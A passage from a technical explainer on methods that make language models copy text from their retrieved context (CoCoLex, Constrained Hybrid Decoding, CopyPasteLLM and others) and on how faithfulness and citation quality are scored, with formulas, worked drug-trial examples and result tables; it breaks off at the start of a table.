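The density term reaches its maximum of 0.4 at a density of about 6.6. Coverage must supply the remaining 0.59, so at least 59 of every 60 tokens must be copies. This is hard to achieve with a method that Long and colleagues describe as a soft constraint, although matches on common words make it easier.

In the drug answers, "But rash was common" lowers the score to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 = 0.88, which is below the threshold, so the writer would have to revise that draft. The threshold doesn't catch the sentence that attaches the 3% to blood pressure, which scores 1.0. The reviewer might object to that sentence, but in the published pseudocode the loop stops based only on the copying score, so it would return the sentence if it were the whole first draft.

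CP-Refine generally produced the most readable answers of the three methods. The amount of copying varied by model under all three, and Mistral-7B, the smallest model tested, generally copied the least.

### Encouraging copying during decoding

A developer with access to the model's token probabilities can adjust them as the model writes. Some decoding methods make copying more likely, while others allow only copying.

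Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, take the gentler approach. They designed their method for legal text, where small changes of wording can matter a great deal. As the model reads the context, the program stores its hidden state at every token (a vector that represents the text up to that point) together with the token that comes next. Later, when the model is about to write a token, the program compares the current hidden state with the stored ones. A close match suggests that the answer has reached a point similar to one in the context, so the token that came next there is a good candidate for copying. Among the *k* closest matches, the probability of copying token *v* is

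$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) \propto \sum_{i\,:\,\text{next token is } v} \exp\left(-\lVert h_t - h_i \rVert\right)$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the current hidden state and *h<sub>i</sub>* a stored one. CoCoLex then mixes these probabilities with the model's own:

$$p(v) = \lambda_t\, p_\theta(v) + (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\text{copy}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = \exp\left(-\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}\right)$$

*H<sub>t</sub>* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them over many tokens, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. When the model is confident, entropy is low, so λ<sub>t</sub> is close to 1 and the model's prediction gets most of the weight. Copying gets more weight when the model is uncertain. The program also averages λ<sub>t</sub> over recent tokens to prevent sudden swings.

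The push toward copying is small. Suppose the model has written "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by" and assigns 50% probability each to "9" and "12". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, λ<sub>t</sub> is about 0.935, leaving a weight of 0.065 for copying. Even if all the copy probability falls on "9", its total probability rises only to about 53%.

If the model is instead almost certain of a wrong figure from parametric knowledge, its entropy is close to zero and copying has almost no weight. CoCoLex should therefore help most with errors the model is unsure about and least with confident ones. Santosh and colleagues rely on research suggesting that models tend to be uncertain when they hallucinate. They report that CoCoLex improved correctness and faithfulness over earlier decoding methods on five legal datasets, especially in long answers.

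### Why models miscopy

A language model can need help to reproduce text from its own prompt exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to copy contract clauses, extracts from scientific articles, Python code and random strings resembling security keys. On average, the models' output was exactly right 51.9% of the time.

Sometimes the model made a copying error in the middle of a passage. One model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in a random string, although it copied the surrounding characters correctly. In other cases the model copied past the end of the requested text or stopped too soon. One model was asked for a full laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence and left out the second.

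Zhang and colleagues explain these errors with a quantity they call the source margin. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The source margin is the score of the next token in the source minus the highest score of any other token. When the model copies correctly, the margin is usually large. Drift tends to occur when the margin falls slightly below zero, and overruns tend to occur when it stays slightly above zero after the passage has ended.

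CopyGen corrects these close calls. It decides whether to start copying, proposes tokens to copy, and checks them one at a time. A small trained component adjusts each margin up or down, and the program accepts tokens until the first one whose adjusted margin isn't positive. CopyGen raised the average rate of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%, a large improvement, but almost three in ten outputs were still wrong.

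These figures also reflect errors other than copying, because an output fails if the model picks the wrong clause or gets the required layout wrong. On contracts, where the model had to put clauses into a structured data format, ordinary fine-tuning without any copying mechanism raised the smallest model's score from 5.7% to 90.1%, so most of its original failures were probably not copying errors.

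The difficulty of choosing the right text also seems to explain why a simple restriction didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues allowed models to generate only tokens consistent with the source, the models averaged 51.6%, no better than without the rule. They say this is because the rule can't determine where the requested passage starts and ends.

### Guaranteeing exact quotes

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes Constrained Hybrid Decoding, a method developed with aircraft maintenance in mind, where mechanics must follow approved manuals exactly. In standard mode, the model writes freely. When it produces an opening square bracket, it enters extraction mode, and a closing bracket returns it to standard mode.

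In extraction mode, the program finds every token that would extend the text since the opening bracket into a longer continuous stretch of some passage. It allows only those tokens and the closing bracket, and gives all others a probability of zero. If the model has copied "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by" so far, the next token can only be "9" or the closing bracket. The model can't write "6" there, however strongly its parametric knowledge favors it. CoCoLex would only have made "9" more likely.

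Signé and colleagues say they know of no earlier system mixing free and copied text that enforced exact quotation in this way, but GopherCite did something very similar in 2022. The main difference is that GopherCite puts one quotation after the claim, while Constrained Hybrid Decoding can place several inside the sentences of an answer.

For comparison, Signé and colleagues had the same models write their own quotations between brackets, without any constraint. The results below are averages over four question-answering collections:

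| Model | Quotations | Found word for word in the context | Exact match with the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unconstrained | 84.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Constrained | 100.0% | 21.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Unconstrained | 63.9% | 24.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Constrained | 98.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Unconstrained | 87.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Constrained | 100.0% | 32.6% |

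Without the constraint, a fair number of the quotations did not appear in the context. For example, a passage described a test open to "anyone irrespective of experience", but a model wrote "anyone in the general public" in brackets, as if quoting the passage. A reader would have no reason to doubt the quotation. On one medical collection, only 37.1% of Mistral-Nemo's unconstrained quotations appeared in the context, compared with 99.2% with the constraint.

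The last column of the table shows that making the quotations exact hardly changed how often they matched the expected answer, except with Mistral-Nemo. The absolute figures are low partly because one collection expects whole free-form sentences, which a short quotation almost never matches. The constraint controls how the model copies but leaves the choice of text to the model. Signé and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss the limits of their guarantee.

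The guarantee also doesn't cover text outside the brackets. "Drug A cured [412 adults]" would satisfy the rule because "412 adults" is an exact quotation from passage [1], even if the passage doesn't support "cured".

The few inexact quotations in the constrained rows seem to occur because some models have single tokens that combine a bracket with a letter, such as "[S", and these don't trigger extraction mode. The model then generates the quotation without the constraint, but it looks the same to the reader as a guaranteed one. Signé and colleagues suggest adding dedicated control tokens to fix this. The constraint also slows answers down. On the collection with the longest passages, they took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for unconstrained quotations.

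### Training a model to copy

A developer can also train a model to prefer copying, so that it needs no special prompt or decoding rule. Two systems of this kind, Front and CopyPasteLLM, use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

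where *r<sub>w</sub>* belongs to the preferred answer and *r<sub>l</sub>* to the rejected one. Each *r* is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, given the question and its context, divided by the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these ratios.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.51 with β = 0.3, the value Long and colleagues used. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so what the model learns depends on how the answers in each pair differ.

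*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* describes two stages of training for Front. In the first, the model learns to produce supporting quotations, each with its document number, before it writes a cited answer. The training data are nearly 8,000 answers that ChatGPT wrote to real search questions, with supporting quotations that ChatGPT also selected. For the drug question, Front would first copy the sentences on blood pressure and rash, then answer in its own words with citations.

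GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, while Front writes the quotations first. A language model chooses each token based on everything it has already written, so Front's quotations can influence the answer. The reader also gets a specific sentence to check.

After the first stage, Front's answers sometimes disagreed with its quotations. To reduce this, the second stage applies DPO to the pairs of GPT and weaker-model answers mentioned earlier, where both answers in a pair are based on the same quotations. This may teach the model other things besides consistency, since the weaker model's answers are probably worse in other ways too. Training encourages Front to quote exactly, but no rule enforces it. The final answer paraphrases the quotations, so it can still distort them.

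CopyPasteLLM learns to copy in the answer itself. Long and colleagues built its training data from 365 questions with their contexts. Of these, 241 came from FaithEval, a collection with counterfactual contexts. Another 108 came from PubMedQA, which has questions about biomedical research, and 16 came from RAGTruth. The recipe has five steps:

1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, writes six candidate answers to each question. Three come from a plain prompt, the attribution prompt and the citation prompt, and the others from CP-Order, CP-Link and CP-Refine.
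2. Automatic filters remove candidates that score poorly on faithfulness to the context, coverage, density, relevance or fluency.
3. An LLM judge compares the remaining candidates two at a time, looking for distortions and false associations. The results give each candidate an Elo rating, as in chess.
4. Where the dataset provides a correct answer, the program appends it to the highest-rated copy-based candidate, which becomes the preferred answer. It appends wrong answers to the other copy-based candidates and rejects them, along with the candidates from the three ordinary prompts.
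5. DPO trains a smaller model, such as Llama-3-8B, on the resulting pairs.

The fourth step produces two kinds of pair. When the rejected answer comes from an ordinary prompt, it contains less copied text than the preferred answer, so the model learns to copy. When the rejected answer comes from a copy-based prompt, both texts are mostly copied and differ most clearly in their conclusions, so the model mainly learns to finish with the answer that the context supports. Long and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they left out the appended answers, so CopyPasteLLM's performance can't be due to copying alone.

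The training set is also larger than the figure of 365 suggests, because each question yields about five pairs, or roughly 1,800 in total. Long and colleagues compare the 365 with the 18,000 samples used by a competing method, Context-DPO, and describe their own data requirement as 50 times smaller. If each Context-DPO sample is a single pair, the difference is closer to tenfold, which is still substantial.

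Long and colleagues also measured how much the finished model copies. These are median values for Llama-3-8B when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Method | Answer length in tokens | Copy coverage | Copy density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution prompt | 199 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 126 | 0.84 | 10.5 |
| CoCoLex | 75 | 0.99 | 50.1 |

More than half of the tokens in the attribution-prompt answers count as copied, even though nobody asked the model to copy. The low density suggests that these are mostly single words and short phrases. CoCoLex is at the other extreme, with a density that implies copied fragments dozens of tokens long, and Long and colleagues suspect that it reproduces the context indiscriminately. This is surprising because its formula only slightly favors copying. One possible explanation is that once an answer has repeated the beginning of a sentence from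 the context, the model's own predictions also favor the rest of it.

CopyPasteLLM falls between the two. It typically copies phrases and clauses and writes about 16% of its tokens itself. The method does not restrict these tokens, which can include the words that join copied fragments.

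## How are faithfulness and citation quality scored?

Copy coverage and copy density don't show whether the context supports an answer, so researchers have invented many separate scores for support. Schreieder and colleagues examined 300 evaluation metrics in their survey. For most of the scores described here, a person or a model decides whether one text supports another.

### The human standard

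*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a rater judges it accurate to say "According to *P*, *s*". For example, the statement that Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks is attributable to passage [1], but the statement that Drug A is safe isn't attributable to passage [2]. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other measures.

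The test works only if the statement has a definite meaning. In the main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old Harrison was when it came out. The system replies, "He was 25 years old." Nobody can check that sentence alone, because it doesn't identify "he." Replacing the pronoun with Harrison's name isn't enough, since he was 25 for only a year. The rater has to judge the full claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports it.

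Rashkin and colleagues use the linguistic term explicature for a sentence rewritten to mean the same on its own as the original did in its context. Some sentences also need a date, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only in late 2016. In the drug example, "It fell by 9 mmHg" would have to become something like "Systolic pressure fell by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks in adults taking Drug A".

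Raters don't have to write out the explicature, but the procedure makes them think about it. They first see the answer without the source and say whether all of it is clear. If it is, they see the source and say whether it supports everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because people read charitably and may use it to work out what an unclear answer was supposed to mean.

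In the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the whole answer, as does misleading wording or the omission of important context. Raters judge a summary as a whole because two pieces of text can each be supported but create a false association together.

Five trained raters judged each answer. Their agreement on support, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), was between 0.69 and 0.79 on four datasets. Their agreement with two of the paper's authors, who rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The authors tended to be stricter when the wording was ambiguous.

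Better training might not remove all of this disagreement, because raters know different things. Suppose a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer gives the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source supports the answer only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

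Human rating is also slow. Even after practice, raters averaged 73 seconds per conversational answer and 264 seconds per summary. Five raters together spend about six minutes on one conversational answer, which is too long for a developer comparing several systems on thousands of questions.

### Scoring by entailment

To automate the judgment, researchers replace the rater with an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first entails the second. The usual procedure has four steps:

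1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences.
2. Pair each statement with the text that should support it. To measure contextual faithfulness, this is the whole context. To measure citation correctness, it is only the cited passages.
3. Run the entailment model on each pair to get a yes or no, or a probability.
4. Average the results.

For example, the answer "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks. Rash was common." scores 1/2. The first sentence passes, but the second fails because a rash rate of 3% doesn't establish that rash was common. If the model had joined the two sentences with "but", the answer would be a single sentence with an unsupported part and would score 0.

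Splitting the answer into individual claims avoids this problem. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) reports both types of score. AutoAIS is the share of sentences that the citations support, and FActScore is the share of claims that are factual. The two scores also measure different properties, since a claim can be factual even if the citations don't support it.

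Splitting also separates a statement from its context. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi et al., 2025) points out that the ALCE benchmark checks every sentence independently, so the entailment model might receive "It establishes the concept of inertia" with no indication of what "it" is. Under AIS, a rater would interpret the sentence using the text around it.

Averaging over sentences can also miss errors that depend on their order. If "The effect had disappeared by week 24" follows the sentence on rash, for example, an entailment model that checks the sentences one at a time would probably still pass them all.

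### AlignScore and MiniCheck

Long and colleagues use two ready-made scorers of this type, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Both measure contextual faithfulness.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore works. It is built on RoBERTa, a fairly small language model used to analyze text rather than generate it. The developers trained it on data from seven language tasks, including entailment, fact verification, paraphrase and summarization, converting each example into a context, a claim and a label for how well the two align.

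To score an answer, AlignScore cuts the context into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It compares every sentence with every chunk, keeps the best result for each sentence, and averages them:

$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \; a(c_i, s_j)$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the *j*-th of *n* sentences, *c<sub>i</sub>* is a chunk, and *a* is the probability that the sentence and chunk align. The output is a number between 0 and 1 for the whole answer.

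Taking the maximum means that each sentence's support has to be in a single chunk. The two drug passages fit together in one chunk, so this makes no difference here. But if they were pages apart in a long report, each chunk would support only half of a sentence that combined the fall in blood pressure with the rash rate, and the sentence could score low despite being faithful.

The average has a different weakness, because it can hide a fabricated sentence. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a fabricated one scores 0.05, the answer gets 0.89, which could also be the score of an answer in which every sentence is slightly doubtful.

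MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) checks one sentence at a time against a document. It outputs a probability that the document supports the sentence, which a developer can convert into a yes or no. Tang et al. trained small models partly on synthetic examples, which they designed so that checking a single sentence requires several facts from the document.

Long and colleagues score the whole answer with AlignScore and its sentences with MiniCheck, and report both on a scale from 0 to 100. The two metrics can rank models differently. For CP-Order answers to RAGTruth questions, Mistral-7B scored 91 on MiniCheck and 72 on AlignScore, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 75 and 95.

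### Counting hallucinated words

A sentence-level score doesn't show which words are wrong. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had people mark the exact stretches of each answer that the context didn't support. From these marks, Long and colleagues computed the hallucination density that they compared with each model's amount of copying. They don't print a formula for it, but the natural one is

$$\text{hallucination density} = \frac{\text{number of words marked as hallucinated}}{\text{number of words in the answer}}$$

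The text "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks. Rash was common" has 14 words. If an annotator marks only "common", the density is 1/14, or 0.07. If the annotator marks the whole second sentence, it is 3/14, or 0.21. Both choices seem defensible, and RAGTruth's annotators sometimes disagreed about exactly which words to mark.

Density also treats all words as equally important. Writing 12 mmHg instead of 9 mmHg changes one word, so it counts for less than a harmless but unsupported remark of five words. Density is another measure of contextual faithfulness. It is useful for comparing models over many answers, where differences in how people mark the boundaries of unsupported text may partly cancel out.

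### Comparing answers with an LLM judge

A researcher can ask a language model which of two answers is better instead of scoring each answer separately. Long and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as their judge. They gave it the context and two anonymous answers, A and B, and told it to assume that the context was correct. The judge returned A, B or a tie.

They compared answers separately for distortions and false associations, each time asking which answer has fewer. Because the question is about the number of errors, not their rate, a short answer may have an advantage. For example, an answer that gives only the rash rate has fewer figures to get wrong than one that also describes the trial.

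Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn these verdicts into numbers. If methods A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 100 points it is 0.64, so if there are no ties, A should win about 64% of the comparisons. After each comparison, the rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant *K*:

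$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

*S<sub>A</sub>* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose both methods start at 1,500 and *K* is 32. If A wins, its rating rises to 1,516 and B's falls to 1,484. A's expected score in the next comparison is then 0.546, so a second win would add only 14.5 points and a loss would subtract 17.5.

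Long and colleagues describe their system only as an "Elo-style" tournament, without giving the starting rating, the value of *K* or the order of the comparisons. In their RAGTruth results, the ratings of the five prompting methods average 1,500 for each model and each kind of hallucination. That is consistent with the standard formula and a starting rating of 1,500, but *K* and the order can't be inferred from it.

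The ratings are relative because their average is fixed. If all five methods produced half as many distortions, their ratings could stay the same. Ratings also can't be compared across models, because each method was compared only with the other four on the same model. Within a model, the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of comparisons each method wins. On RAGTruth questions with Llama-3.1-8B, CP-Refine had a distortion rating of 1,646 and CP-Link had 1,401, so by the formula CP-Refine should win about 80% of their comparisons.

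Small gaps are less informative, partly because the order of the comparisons affects the result. In the example with *K* = 32, A ends at 1,498.5 after a win followed by a loss, but at 1,501.5 after a loss followed by a win. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but not for a fixed set of answers.

*Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that ratings of language models stabilized when researchers used at least 100 different orderings of the same comparisons, and that a low *K* works better for closely matched models. It also found that model A could beat B, and B beat C, without A beating C, especially when the models performed similarly. A single list of ratings can't represent that pattern. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, also lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with using Elo for language models.

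The judge's verdicts measure contextual faithfulness only in part, because they leave out fabrications.

### Citation recall and precision

Scoring citations takes an extra step because each statement has its own set of sources. The standard definitions come from ALCE, the benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, whose output φ(*premise*, *statement*) is 1 if the premise entails the statement and 0 otherwise. Below, *s<sub>i</sub>* is a statement and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set of passages it cites.

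Citation recall is a property of statements. A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \varnothing \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\text{concat}(C_i),\, s_i) = 1$$

Otherwise its recall is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its statements.

Citation precision is a property of individual citations. ALCE first defines when a citation *c* is irrelevant to its statement:

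$$\varphi(c,\, s_i) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}),\, s_i) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages can support the statement without that passage. A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision of an answer is the average precision of its citations.

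Suppose a model answers the drug question with "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks [1][2]. Rash was common [2]." The passages together entail the first sentence, so its recall is 1. Passage [2] doesn't entail that rash was common, so the second sentence has a recall of 0, and the answer as a whole has a recall of 1/2. There are three citations to mark for precision:

| Citation | Reason | Precision |
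|---|---|---|
| [1] after the first sentence | Passage [1] supports the sentence alone | 1 |
| [2] after the first sentence | Passage [2] doesn't support the sentence alone, and passage [1] supports it without help | 0 |
| [2] after the second sentence | The sentence has a recall of 0, so its citations can't count | 0 |

The answer's precision is therefore 1/3. Papers often combine the two numbers into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* defines as

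$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 is therefore 0.4. If the entailment model had accepted 3% as "common", recall would be 1, precision 2/3 and F1 0.8. That one decision about a vague word would double the score, although such decisions have much less effect on a score over a thousand questions.

Citation recall and citation precision both measure whether citations are correct, but precision also penalizes unnecessary ones. It doesn't require the smallest possible set, so if two passages each support a statement alone, both citations count. Gao and colleagues reason that readers may welcome a second source for something like medical advice.

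The definition of an irrelevant citation has a flaw. Suppose a third passage reported both the fall in blood pressure and the rash rate, and the model combined the two findings in one sentence citing "[2][3]". Passage [3] supports the whole sentence and passage [2] supports only the part about rash, so ALCE marks [2] as irrelevant, although a careful writer might well include it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that no existing model could reliably recognize partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it, with poor results.

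*ALiiCE* (2024) discusses a case of this kind and evaluates individual claims instead of whole sentences. In the drug example, [2] would then get credit for the claim about rash. The paper also notes that several long passages joined together may exceed the entailment model's length limit, so the evidence might be cut off.

ALCE reports correctness and fluency alongside its citation scores, partly because a system can easily get near-perfect citation scores by copying a passage without trying to answer the question. On the ASQA questions, Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, far above ChatGPT's usual scores, but the copied text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT.

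### Judging citations against everything retrieved

ALCE scores citations using only the passages the model cited. Xu and colleagues argue that the quality of a citation also depends on what else the model could have cited. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full marks for recall, even if the search also returned a physics textbook. ALCE also gives no credit for citing a passage that supports only part of a statement, even when no better passage exists and the citation still helps the reader.

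The CiteEval framework therefore uses the question, the full answer and all the retrieved passages. In the first of three steps, a rater (a person or a language model) decides where each sentence could have come from: the retrieved passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's parametric knowledge. Only sentences with at least partial support in the passages go on to the next two steps. A sentence such as "You asked whether Drug A works" needs no citation, so CiteEval leaves it out of the average, whereas ALCE would give it a recall of 0.

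Next, the rater edits the citations. They delete a citation if it is misleading, if a better source is available, or if other citations already suffice. They add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source, or increase credibility. Finally, the rater grades the original citations from 1 to 5 in light of those edits.

For "Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks [1][2]", a rater would delete [2] and might give a 4, the grade for a sentence with one slightly unnecessary citation. "Rash was common [2]" would probably get a lower grade, but not the lowest, because passage [2] is the right source and the problem is in the wording.

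Xu and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,200 answers from four models. The retrieved passages supported 87.0% of the sentences, while 9.3% followed from earlier sentences, 3.1% came from parametric knowledge and 0.6% repeated the question. The raters left 67.8% of citations unchanged, and their most common edit was adding missing evidence.

The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o carry out the same steps. It averages two grades, one that GPT-4o assigns directly and one from a regression that estimates how much each type of edit should cost. Missing or inferior sources turned out to cost more than superfluous ones. On 1,000 of the answers, Xu and colleagues compared several scores with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

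| Score | Model used | Correlation, single sentences | Correlation, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE-style recall | T5-XXL | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| LQAC recall, which follows a similar approach | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Comparing the first and last rows overstates CiteEval's advantage, because much of the difference seems to come from using a stronger model. The gap between the last two rows is a fairer estimate of what the new framework adds. Even that comparison favors CiteEval somewhat, since the human raters followed the same guidelines that its prompts contain. Raters who cared only about whether the cited passage supports the sentence might agree more with the older scores.

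CiteEval also reports two averages, and the choice between them can change a ranking. One covers every sentence that needs a citation and penalizes those without one. The other covers only sentences with citations, because users of commercial search tools often can't see what else the system retrieved. Llama-3-70B ranked first by the first average, with 0.909 to GPT-4o's 0.898, but GPT-4o ranked first by the second, with 0.949 to 0.926. LongCite-8B, which was specially trained to cite sources, scored 0.846 when only cited sentences counted and 0.559 when sentences missing a needed citation counted too.

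If no passage supports a sentence, CiteEval classifies it as parametric knowledge and doesn't rate its citations, a gap that Xu and colleagues don't discuss. An unsupported sentence such as "Drug A also lowers cholesterol [2]" would drop out of the average, although it is a fabrication with a false citation. ALCE would give it a 0 for both recall and precision. Only about 3% of sentences fell into this category, but they are the ones a reader most needs to know about, so a developer who uses CiteEval should also measure contextual faithfulness.

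### Which properties the scores detect

The four cited statements from the first section make it possible to compare these scores directly. The table shows what each score should give if its raters or models make no mistakes:

| Statement and how it came about | Entailment from the whole context | ALCE recall | CiteEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "9 mmHg [1]", taken from a misprint in passage [1] | Supported | 1 | High |
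| "Once-daily tablet [2]", from parametric knowledge | Unsupported | 0 | Not rated |
| "9 mmHg [2]", taken from passage [1] | Supported | 0 | Low |
| "9 mmHg [1]", from parametric knowledge | Supported | 1 | High |

The first column of results measures contextual faithfulness, so it can't detect the wrong number in "9 mmHg [2]". ALCE and CiteEval measure citation correctness and do detect it. AIS can measure either property, depending on whether the rater sees the whole context or only the cited passage.

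The first and last rows have identical results, although only the last statement is true. None of these scores measures factual truth or citation faithfulness. CiteEval has a category for parametric knowledge, but its instructions reserve it for statements that can't be found in or inferred from the passages, the question or the rest of the answer. If the model wrote 9 from parametric knowledge and passage [1] happens to agree, CiteEval attributes the statement to the passage.

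An experiment by Rashkin and colleagues shows how often such agreement can occur. As a check on their method, they had two models answer questions in a conversation without seeing the source document. Raters then compared the answers with that document. Among the answers clear enough to judge, the document fully supported 25.2% of the smaller model's and 21.8% of the larger model's.

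## Can the scores be trusted on copied text?

Long and colleagues score copy-based answers with AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models trained to recognize whether a text supports a statement. Supported statements usually share many words with their source, and shared words are easier to detect than entailment. A model could therefore learn to rely mainly on this overlap, and would then give copied answers higher scores whether or not they were faithful.

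These four sentences about the drug trial show the difference:

| | Supported by the passages | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly copied | Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks. | Drug A lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg at 12 weeks in 3% of adults taking Drug A. |
| Reworded | Systolic pressure fell 9 mmHg by week 12 on Drug A. | Blood pressure returned to normal on Drug A. |

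A scorer that measures support should rank both sentences in the left column above both in the right column, while one that measures overlap would rank the top row above the bottom row. Most research on which ranking scorers produce comes from summarization, where people have worried about this for longer.

### Do scores rise with copying?

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, trained five versions of the same model to write news headlines. They sorted the training examples into four groups by how much of each headline came from its article, then trained one version on each group and a fifth on all the examples. The versions that copied more scored higher on average on all three automatic faithfulness metrics tested.

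Human raters agreed with the metrics, so that doesn't prove the metrics wrong. The version that copied least had a copy coverage of 50%, and raters called its headlines faithful 72% of the time. The version that copied most had a coverage of 87%, and raters called its headlines faithful 89% of the time. But a new method can still look more faithful just by copying more.

To correct for this, Ladhak and colleagues compare each system with a hypothetical one that copies equally often. The four group versions give four points on a curve of faithfulness against coverage, and a system has better "effective faithfulness" if it lies above the curve. The table below uses their human ratings, with straight lines drawn between the four points:

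| System | Coverage | Rated faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model fits worst, and DAE-based training uses only the words that the DAE metric labels as supported. Both beat ordinary training by 3 to 4 points, but they also copy more, and neither reaches the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes one headline from each group version and picks the least copied one that a retrained metric classifies as faithful. With only 200 headlines per system, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

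This correction suits researchers who want summaries in new words and regard copying as a kind of cheating. It works less well for methods designed to copy, because comparing them at equal coverage would remove the effect they aim for. A developer who doesn't mind copied text can count the whole gain, as long as the scorer measures it fairly.

Early scores probably couldn't be trusted on copied text. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, describe a summarizer that wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898". She was born on that date and had just died at 117, so the summarizer had joined two copied fragments into a false statement. They found that an entailment model couldn't tell supported sentences from unsupported ones when both overlapped heavily with the source. They suggest that such models rely on lexical overlap because their training datasets reward it. On news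 summaries, the entailment model's scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.03. Their own metric, which turns a summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers, reached 0.32.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) measured how closely faithfulness scores track copying. DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with copy density but only 0.38 with human judgments of faithfulness. For FactCC, another trained metric, the figures were 0.59 and 0.36. Copy density alone matched human judgments about as well as DAE did, although it doesn't measure meaning.

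DAE also ranked 80% of pairs of summarization systems in the same order as people did, but copy density did so for 81%. Among systems that were faithful but copied relatively little, DAE's accuracy fell to 38% and copy density's to 40%, both worse than chance. Those systems had similar amounts of overlap, so overlap didn't help rank them.

### Copied sentences that mislead

If scorers reward copying, it matters how often copied text goes wrong. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that only select text from a news article and never rewrite it. Annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them:

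| Problem | What happens | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
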